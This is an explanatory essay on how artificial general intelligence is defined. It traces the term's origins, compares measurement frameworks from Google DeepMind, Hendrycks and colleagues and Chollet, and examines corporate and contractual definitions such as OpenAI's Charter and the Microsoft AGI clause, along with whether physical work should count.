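# Defining artificial general intelligence, and why operating physical equipment is treated as a key capability

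## What is artificial general intelligence, and where did the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The field has no agreed definition beyond that. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about how wide the range must be, which people the system should match, and whether the tasks should include physical work such as cooking a meal or repairing a pump. The disagreement matters in practice. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024) that OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, present AGI as central to their purpose, and that the British and American governments mention it in official AI documents. When the chipmaker Nvidia's chief executive declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he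 gave no definition or test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Most AI systems built before the 2020s were narrow. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was superhuman at Go but useless for anything else, as Mitchell explained in Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025). Narrow systems can still perform difficult tasks. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* classifies the models that drive cars as narrow because they can only drive.

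A general system could do unrelated jobs, such as drafting a contract and finding the fault in a computer program, and it could learn a new kind of job without engineers rebuilding it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came much closer to this than Deep Blue did. Their basic training is predicting the next word in a text, yet users can ask them about almost anything.

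How general a system is differs from how able it is. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but extremely narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Many people now confuse generality with ability, and use "AGI" to mean what researchers call superintelligence, AI that is better than people at everything.

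### Origin of the term

AI researchers hoped to build machines with general intelligence before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, who expected a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years. He said it would do things such as read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Neither prediction came true, and for decades afterwards, as Mitchell recounts, only narrow AI systems succeeded.

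The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud was worried partly about military production. He argued that there had always been a limit on how fast a country could arm itself, because people get tired, make mistakes and resist orders. A fully automated war industry would remove that limit, and rivals of roughly equal strength would then feel pressure to start building first.

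Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence at nearly any stage of industrial or military work, from running a mine or a factory to flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or copy the brain's design, as long as they could do these jobs.

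The people who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper at the time. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* he knew was too controversial. He conceded in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better, and by his account the book came out under that title in 2005. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper a few years after he adopted the phrase.

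Goertzel avoided the term "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil then used for much the same thing. One reason was that its natural opposite, "weak AI", is a poor description of a program that can beat a chess champion. Another was that philosophers also used "strong AI" for a different idea, which Goertzel summarizes as the view that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind should count as having one.

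The new name described a goal, but it also divided the field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Mitchell describes it as an attempt by frustrated researchers to return to AI's original aim after years of work on single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that separated researchers pursuing the real goal from those supposedly wasting their time. Some of the "narrow" work, such as research on games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

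Those who revived the term thought of general intelligence mainly as a capacity to learn. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter written for Goertzel's book, Voss (2002) called it "the ability to learn anything" and held that a system's ability to acquire new skills matters more than the skills it already has. Wang and Goertzel, in the *Introduction* to a later volume on the foundations of the field, likewise described a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. Most people now think of AGI in terms of human performance instead, and a system could do well by one standard and badly by the other. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, still applies the learning standard, and told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire Internet first.

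### Did the term originally cover physical work?

According to the 2025 Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term dates from the mid-20th century and at first meant a computer that could do any task a person can, including making a cup of coffee or fixing a car. Most of the field then narrowed the meaning because robotics lagged behind computing.

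The first known use of the term is Gubrud's, which does not match the date. The ambition to build such a machine does go back to the middle of the twentieth century, and it included physical work, since Minsky expected his machine to grease a car. The coffee example comes from a later test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

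The definitions in the early texts that use the term "artificial general intelligence" require less than this. Gubrud described systems that replace human brains in a mine or a factory. He imagined them with direct access to automated prototyping machines and test benches, but his definition does not require dexterity.

Voss went further and argued against giving early systems much of a body. Helen Keller was deaf and blind and Stephen Hawking was severely paralysed, yet both attained high intelligence, so Voss concluded that rich senses and motor skills are not essential to developing AGI. He called robotics a "costly sideshow" at that stage and planned to test his prototype in a two-dimensional virtual world. But he insisted that an AGI must be able to act, whether by communicating, exploring or manipulating an external device. His chapter is weaker evidence about what he thought a finished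 system should be able to do, because he was describing the cheapest route to AGI.

Some evidence, however, suggests that physical work was part of the goal AGI researchers inherited, even where definitions didn't mention it. Bryson recalls that people who described their work as AGI were openly pursuing a system that could do everything humans could do, and Mitchell writes that they wanted to recapture the aspirations of the pioneers.

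The later narrowing of the definition is easier to document. Researchers found it far easier to build a program that wins at chess than a robot that folds laundry or fixes plumbing. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. Mitchell writes that people then narrowed the definition of AGI to cognitive tasks, which a person can do by thinking, communicating and using a computer, without physical skill. Some narrowed it further, to the economically valuable part of what a person can do at a computer. The popular account is therefore right that expectations shrank as robotics lagged, but wrong to suggest that the term once had a settled meaning that included making coffee.

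### What a definition has to settle

The word "general" is disputed. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, since every system is better at some problems than at others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in people or machines, because different problems require different abilities, and those abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. If Gopnik is right, calling a system "general" means little without specifying the tasks it must perform and the standard it must meet.

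An AI model is a trained program that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The choice of harness can greatly affect a score. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one benchmark with a standard harness and 99.9% with another that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

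Anyone who defines AGI makes at least six choices, whether or not they spell them out.

1. Which tasks count. The range might cover everything a person can do, everything a person can do at a computer, or only work that someone would pay for. There is also the matter of how many tasks a system must master before it stops being narrow. A 2023 proposal by Google DeepMind researchers graded systems in some detail and still, as Scientific American noted, left both the tasks and their number open.

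2. Which people are the comparison. An unskilled adult, a typical professional and the best expert in each field set very different bars. The bar also moves over time. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan points out that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago.

3. How well and how reliably the system must perform. A good average can hide strange failures. In early 2025 Science News described models that answered doctoral-level science questions accurately and then miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

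4. How autonomously it must work. Most tests hand the system a well-defined problem with a known answer. People at work often have to find out what the problem is, decide whether it is worth solving, and know when to give up.

5. At what cost. OpenAI's o3 model made a large advance in December 2024 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, but each puzzle cost about $30 in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. A definition with no limit on cost gives full credit for the $3,000 answer.

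6. Whether physical tasks count, and if they do, whether the system has to perform them with a body of its own.

Whether today's large language models count as AGI depends on these choices. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four scholars at its San Diego campus, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, judge that current models already are AGI. Their standard requires depth as well as breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. If we changed only the sixth choice and also required a system to mend a leaking pipe in a house it has never seen, the same models would fail because a chatbot has no hands.

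### Three degrees of physical reach

Even if a definition of artificial general intelligence leaves out manual work, an AI system can still affect the physical world by directing people, controlling equipment, or using manual skill through a robot. Making coffee, for example, can involve any of the three.

To direct people, a system only needs to communicate. It talks someone through grinding the coffee beans and heating the water, and that person does the physical work. The person also uses a good deal of skill that goes unnoticed, such as spotting that the filter is missing.

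Equipment control means operating existing machines, instruments or robots by sending them commands through a computer. The machine needs actuators, which are parts such as motors or valves that produce movement or another physical effect, and a programmable interface, which is the set of commands that software uses to read and control the device. To make coffee with a suitable machine, for example, an AI system checks the water level, sends the command to brew, and reads back the temperature. Someone still has to fill the tank and put a cup under the spout beforehand, unless other machines do that too. Gubrud's examples of a factory and an aeroplane fit this definition most naturally, since the machinery already exists and the AI replaces the people running it.

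Manual skill is the ability to handle varied objects in unfamiliar places, whether with human hands or robot arms. Wozniak's coffee test requires it because the robot has to find the kitchen, work out which cupboard holds the mugs, and use a coffee machine it has not seen before. Minsky's example of greasing a car also requires it, at least if the machine must be able to grease any car.

Using a robot arm can involve either equipment control or manual skill. If a factory arm repeats a fixed path over identical parts, an AI agent that starts, stops and adjusts it is controlling equipment. Manual skill is needed when the parts vary, the surroundings are new, and the system has to work out the movements on the spot.

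## How do researchers define AGI by mental ability?

Most researchers who try to make AGI measurable define it by mental ability and leave out manual skill, but they disagree about what to measure. A Google DeepMind framework compares systems with skilled adults across a wide range of tasks, while a group led by the Center for AI Safety adapts tests that psychologists give to people. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, looks at how efficiently a system learns and discounts skill that comes from large amounts of training data.

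### Levels of AGI

The most prominent of these frameworks comes from "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). After reviewing nine earlier definitions, the paper proposes a series of levels rather than a single threshold, similar to the agreed levels of automation that policymakers use to discuss self-driving cars. "Levels of AGI" judges systems only by what they can do, so a system doesn't need to be conscious, think like a human or be deployed to qualify.

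The framework is a grid with two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
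| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. A system could therefore write better English than most of the world's population and still fall short of the Competent level.

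A system's overall level depends on how well it does on most cognitive tasks, not on its best results. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports the same rating for systems from about 2024. The writer Benjamin Todd says in *Do we already have AGI?* that a 2025 update of the framework also kept that rating. All of these ratings predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't cover the newest models.

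The Competent level comes closest to what most earlier authors meant by AGI. OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, is closer to the Virtuoso level. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may simply have different levels in mind.

Autonomy has a separate scale, because people choose how much control to hand over. It runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Someone who asks a language model to summarize a set of documents is using it as a consultant. At the expert level, the AI leads the work and a person gives guidance and feedback. More capable systems make the higher levels workable, but people can still choose a lower one. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a learner or an enthusiast may prefer a car without that ability.

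Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become practical only at about the level of Virtuoso AGI. Companies use the word "agent" more freely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that OpenAI applies the word to systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". When autonomy is rated separately from ability, the launch of such a product shows how people are using a model, but other evidence is needed to judge how able the model is.

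### Why physical tasks are not a prerequisite

The general column of the grid covers only non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues point out that most definitions focus on cognitive tasks and that robots lag behind other AI. In their view, physical ability makes a system more general, but a system can be an AGI without it. They accept that a machine might need a body to learn some facts about the world. A body would then help the machine reach AGI but would still not be part of the definition.

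Leaving out physical tasks is a choice about how to use a word, and the paper does not try to prove that handling objects takes no intelligence. Someone who disagrees with that choice could add physical tasks to the general column and keep the rest of the grid.

### What the levels leave open

Morris and colleagues offered no benchmark, so the list of tasks isn't settled. They guessed that a system would have to pass a very high share of them, though probably not 100%. A critic can show fairly easily that a system isn't AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, but showing that a system is AGI would take a large and varied set of tests that testers keep adding to.

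Who runs those tests also matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses how well different definitions could settle a claim that AGI has arrived, praises the framework for its precise position on autonomy. But there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or benchmarks, and those decisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems being tested.

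The grid also divides performance into six levels but generality into only two categories, narrow and general. A model that handles forty kinds of office work could land in the same column as one that handles four thousand. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* sets out levels of generality as well.

### From levels to a cognitive profile

Three of the 2023 authors, including Shane Legg, have since worked on the missing test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

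- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as text, speech and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and self-control

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

An evaluator would give a system many tasks for each faculty, give people the same tasks under the same conditions, and calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The tasks should be kept private, so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data, and an independent party should audit them. The resulting cognitive profile shows how the system ranks against people on each of the ten faculties.

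The new standard compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whereas the 2023 grid used people skilled at the task in question. Many adults in the new sample can't program at all, so beating its median at programming would be less impressive than reaching the grid's Competent level. The new standard is stricter about weaknesses, though. Under the grid, a system could be a Competent AGI with a few glaring weaknesses, because it only had to do well on most tasks. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

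The new framework also brings back some physical skills. Under generation, it lists the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators", along with using a computer and using tools. It counts only how well the system carries out an action, because other faculties cover deciding what to do. The framework does not describe touch, smell or the sense of temperature in detail, though Burnell and colleagues note that these senses could help a system that cooks or works in manufacturing.

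Burnell and colleagues don't score any real systems, and their three sample profiles are hypothetical. They consider existing benchmarks inadequate, partly because many are public and few good tests cover attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition. They want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. But they note that a test of historical knowledge doesn't measure a system's memory if the system can search the internet during the test. At a minimum, they say, the people in the comparison group should have the same tools.

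### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Definition of AGI* by scoring existing models. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the test. Having a degree is therefore not enough, and probably few graduates would meet this standard. The system does not have to match the combined knowledge of all experts, though.

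The test follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They use a statistical method called factor analysis to find clusters of test scores that rise and fall together. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test, for example, will probably do well on another. Psychologists interpret each cluster as an ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as scanning a maze for a path at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory to some degree.

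Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each of them 10% of the total.

| Ability | An example of what a system must do |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits a set of dates and flights |
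| Working memory | Add a number to a list and then reverse the list |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat pattern that can't fold into a cube |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds |

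Each ability has parts with their own weights. Mathematics, for example, is worth 10 points, with 2 each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 4 out of 10, with 2 points for arithmetic, 1 each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus.

People award these points by judgement. The framework describes each task and gives examples, but it has no fixed set of questions that a computer could mark. A grader may use existing benchmarks as evidence, though a high benchmark score does not usually prove that a system has mastered the task. The grader can also reword questions to catch a model that has memorized the answers. Grading by judgement makes the test harder to game and easier to keep up to date, but Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that two careful graders can reach different totals.

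Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a total score of 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, a total of 57%. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they could not keep learning from new experience after training. In August 2026, the group's website still listed official scores for only these two models. Todd, who did not run the test, expected GPT-5.4 with a harness to beat GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. OpenAI has since superseded GPT-5.4.

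The points do not measure effort, so a score of 57% does not mean that a little over half the work toward AGI is done. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott described GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, but they thought that ordinary engineering would close most of the gaps, while memory storage needed a breakthrough. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and a total can hide a severe weakness. A system could score 90% and still forget everything it learned the day before, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the separate abilities alongside the total.

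The zero for memory also depends on what counts as remembering. Engineers can give a model a very long context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once, or let it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", which use a strength to cover for a missing ability and break down as work accumulates over weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, and say it doesn't matter how the system keeps track of information if it does so well. A model that keeps good notes could therefore do better on DeepMind's test than on Hendrycks's, though both are meant to measure memory.

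### AGI and "replacement AI"

The score leaves out motor skill and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Some of their questions concern physical objects, such as which way a zipper should move to close a suitcase, but the system only has to answer the questions, not handle the objects.

*A Definition of AGI* uses a separate term, "replacement AI", for an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete. A system could get a perfect AGI score and still not be replacement AI, because it might be unable to do physical work such as mending a pipe, or might cost more to run than the person it would replace.

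The distinction matters for predicting how AGI would affect jobs, because a high AGI score does not mean that AI will automate them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. One example is an AI that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

A test that reveals an ability in people may not reveal the same ability in a machine. In the 1970s, many researchers believed that chess required the full range of human reasoning. Then Deep Blue won by searching through huge numbers of moves, and its builders learned very little about thinking. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, which shows an ability that would help with other things, while a program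 may have got its skill in some other way.

Developers can make a system skilled without making it intelligent, by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet imagines a program with a table that lists a good action for each example situation. In a new situation, the program uses the action listed for the most similar example. With enough examples it could play any video game well, but it would be useless at anything else, no matter how many more were added.

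François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. How impressive it is that a system has learned a task depends on three things: its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (the useful new information it received in training), and the generalization difficulty (how far the real task differs from the training examples).

To put numbers on these, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and let H(*S*) be its length. H(*S* | *X*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* if it can use *X* for free. Write *I* for the system before training and *T* for the shortest program that gets the best possible score on the training examples. Then:

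Priors = [H(*S*) − H(*S* | *I*)] ÷ H(*S*)

Generalization difficulty = H(*S* | *T*, *I*) ÷ H(*S*)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contained. Generalization difficulty is the share still missing from the original system and a perfect answer to the training examples combined. Both lie between 0 and 1. Experience is the amount by which new data could shorten what remains to be worked out at each step of training, added up over all the steps and divided by H(*S*), so repeating a lesson the system has already learned adds nothing to it.

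An example from the paper shows why the simplest rule that fits the training examples may not be enough. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the next case is −0.1 and the right label is "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right.

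Schematically, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula weights each task by how much we value it, averages over the tasks, and gives less credit to a system that only sometimes learns the task. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both begin with priors of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.8, dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1 for the first and 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 for the second, so the faster learner gets twice the credit. If engineers had instead built in most of the solution, the priors would be larger and the generalization difficulty smaller, and both changes would lower the system's score.

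No general method can calculate algorithmic complexity exactly, so researchers cannot use this formula to score a chatbot directly. Its practical use is in designing tests. Chollet built the original ARC puzzles to require only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or very early in life, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles avoid words and learned symbols because these would favor whoever had studied more. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, puts agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, according to the AGI Society.

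*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and took this as support for Chollet's approach. The result does show that accuracy alone leaves out a great deal, but the survey compared cost with performance, while Chollet's main formula is about information. He treats computing cost as a separate kind of efficiency that could be added. A system could be cheap to run and still have needed a vast amount of training data.

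This definition gives no date for AGI's arrival. Chollet regards general intelligence as a spectrum and uses "general" AI for systems about as general as people. He doesn't rule out physical tasks in principle. His formula works for any set of situations and responses, and one of his examples is what a robot senses and how it moves. Whether mending a pipe counts depends on the range of tasks we decide to value.

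A model trained on much of the written internet could therefore rate highly on the DeepMind grid but poorly by this measure if it needed all that text to acquire its skills. Early AGI researchers' focus on learning differs from today's focus on human performance in the same way.

### Are people general?

All three approaches use people as a reference point. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) think this is a mistake because people are not general, as they explain in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Evolution made us good at what survival required, such as moving around and making sense of what we see. We are bad at many other things, but we rarely notice because we can't easily perceive what we are missing. For example, many people consider Magnus Carlsen the best chess player of all time, but he is good only in comparison with other people, since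 it is not especially hard to write a program that beats him.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if human intelligence is not truly general, a definition that calls a system general because it matches people contradicts itself. They direct this criticism at the "well-educated adult" standard and at Chollet, who wrote that human cognition is general only in a limited sense. A definition could avoid the problem by covering every computable task, but they argue that no system with finite resources could satisfy it. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems.

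They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, so different systems could be used to predict protein structures and to fold laundry.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a human brain, like an idealized computer, could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems fair, since we compare AI with actual people, not with what a brain could do given unlimited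 resources.

Chollet had already given a better defense of a human standard in 2019. He agrees that people are specialized, and compares intelligence with physical fitness. A very fit person would die on the surface of Venus, and the human body is useless in most of the universe, but it still makes sense to call someone fit because we have a certain range of activities in mind. A measure of intelligence likewise needs a stated range of tasks, and the tasks that matter to people are the only range we can currently assess well. He also notes that the No Free Lunch theorem weights every possible problem equally, which is very different from the mix of problems in our universe.

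On this reading, "general" means roughly as broad as human ability, and a definition that states this openly is consistent, even if the word is a little grand. Todd adds that the human level matters in practice because an AI that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce than a tool. The alternative also requires choosing a range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict theirs to tasks with "utility" and leave others to define that word.

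Their objection does expose a limit of human-based tests, which give no credit for abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the example of AI systems that perceive the world through lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and say that future versions of their framework will need to account for such abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues also complain that Hassabis's definition, which covers the cognitive tasks people can do, seems to leave out physical ones such as walking. Chollet's reply does not address this complaint. If "general" means as broad as human ability, it includes people's physical abilities, and anyone who leaves them out needs a separate reason.

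## How do companies, contracts and laws define AGI?

Some definitions of AGI can determine which company has the right to sell a model, or whether someone goes to prison for building one. Companies have mostly defined AGI in terms of work and money, while lawmakers have been more concerned with danger.

### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company also promises there to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests doing this when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would therefore have to predict when a rival will meet the definition, which is harder than recognizing AGI once it exists.

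"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that does excellent work only while a person directs each step. The Charter gives no scale for autonomy, so it is unclear whether a system qualifies if it works alone for a week and then needs a manager's approval. The plural "systems" leaves room for a collection of specialized programs. One program could do the accounts and another could design bridges, and together they might meet the definition even though neither is general.

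"Outperform humans" does not specify which humans. A system could outperform the typical bookkeeper but not the best one. Morris and colleagues placed the Charter's definition near their Virtuoso level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but the Charter doesn't give a percentile. It also doesn't mention cost, whereas "replacement AI" has to be cheaper than the people it replaces.

"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest phrase to apply. "Most" presumably means more than half, but the Charter doesn't say what to count.

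### Do physical jobs count?

The phrase covers physical jobs such as roofing and nursing, because they are economically valuable. But a system only has to outperform people at most economically valuable work, so it could qualify without doing any physical work if cognitive work makes up more than half of the total.

In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. These jobs consist mostly of cognitive tasks. An AI that outperformed people at all of them and no others would therefore fall short of "most" work, whether measured by number of jobs or by wages, though not by much on wages.

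However, jobs that require someone to be present also include cognitive tasks, such as a nurse's record-keeping. Counting tasks instead of whole jobs can change the answer, as in this invented economy of 100 people who all work the same hours:

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly pay | Share of time on cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 30 | $60 | All |
| Nurse | 30 | $40 | One third |
| Cleaner | 40 | $20 | None |

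Suppose an AI outperforms people at every cognitive task but can't do any physical ones. It can take over one occupation out of three, or 33%. It can do all of the analysts' hours and a third of the nurses', which together make up 40% of all hours. Those hours earn $2,200 of the economy's $3,800 in hourly wages, or 58%. This AI is AGI if we measure work by wages, but not if we measure it by hours or occupations.

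The wage count can also change while the AI stays the same. If cheap AI drives analysts' pay down to $20 an hour, cognitive tasks account for only $1,000 of the remaining $2,600 in wages, or 38%, and the system no longer qualifies. Anyone using this count would have to fix wages at some earlier date.

Counting only "economically valuable" work also treats tasks that need the same skill differently. A robot that could make coffee both in a café and for a guest at home might get credit only for the café work, because only that work is paid.

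OpenAI has also defined AGI without any of this counting, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" (*Our vision for the future of AGI*). A system that can't lift a box could easily qualify under that wording. OpenAI's new principles focus less on a future AGI and more on present concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In *Our principles*, OpenAI still expects periods when it must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

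### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreements

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a commercial licence to its technology. The licence covered only systems that came before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. This limit was meant to stop one investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI had promised would benefit everyone.

It also gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early, to escape its obligations, and Microsoft an incentive to dispute the declaration. Under a definition as loose as the Charter's, either company could have argued its side.

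In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profit it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The figure came from documents that reporters had obtained.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Less now depended on the outcome, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came sooner. The panel's decision could still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It could also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods before the 2030 expiry date. The companies did not say in the announcement which definition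 of AGI the panel would use.

Six months later the companies dropped the AGI trigger. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms that the AGI clause is gone.

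*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*, from heise online, says the old clause gave Microsoft the right to terminate the agreement once AGI arrived. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own description of its structure at the time, in which AGI fell outside Microsoft's licence and Microsoft stood to lose from its arrival.

### Why profit is a poor measure of generality

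A narrow business can be very profitable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mainly from advertising, but those earnings don't make its advertising system generally intelligent.

A general system can also earn very little. If two companies released equally capable models that could do any office job, they would probably cut prices to compete for customers, and a third company might give a similar model away. All three could make little profit, while a single company with the same model and no competitors would earn far more. Profit depends on competition, costs and patents as well as on what the system can do. It also does not measure whether a system can do physical work, since a dollar earned by a robot counts the same as a dollar earned by a chatbot.

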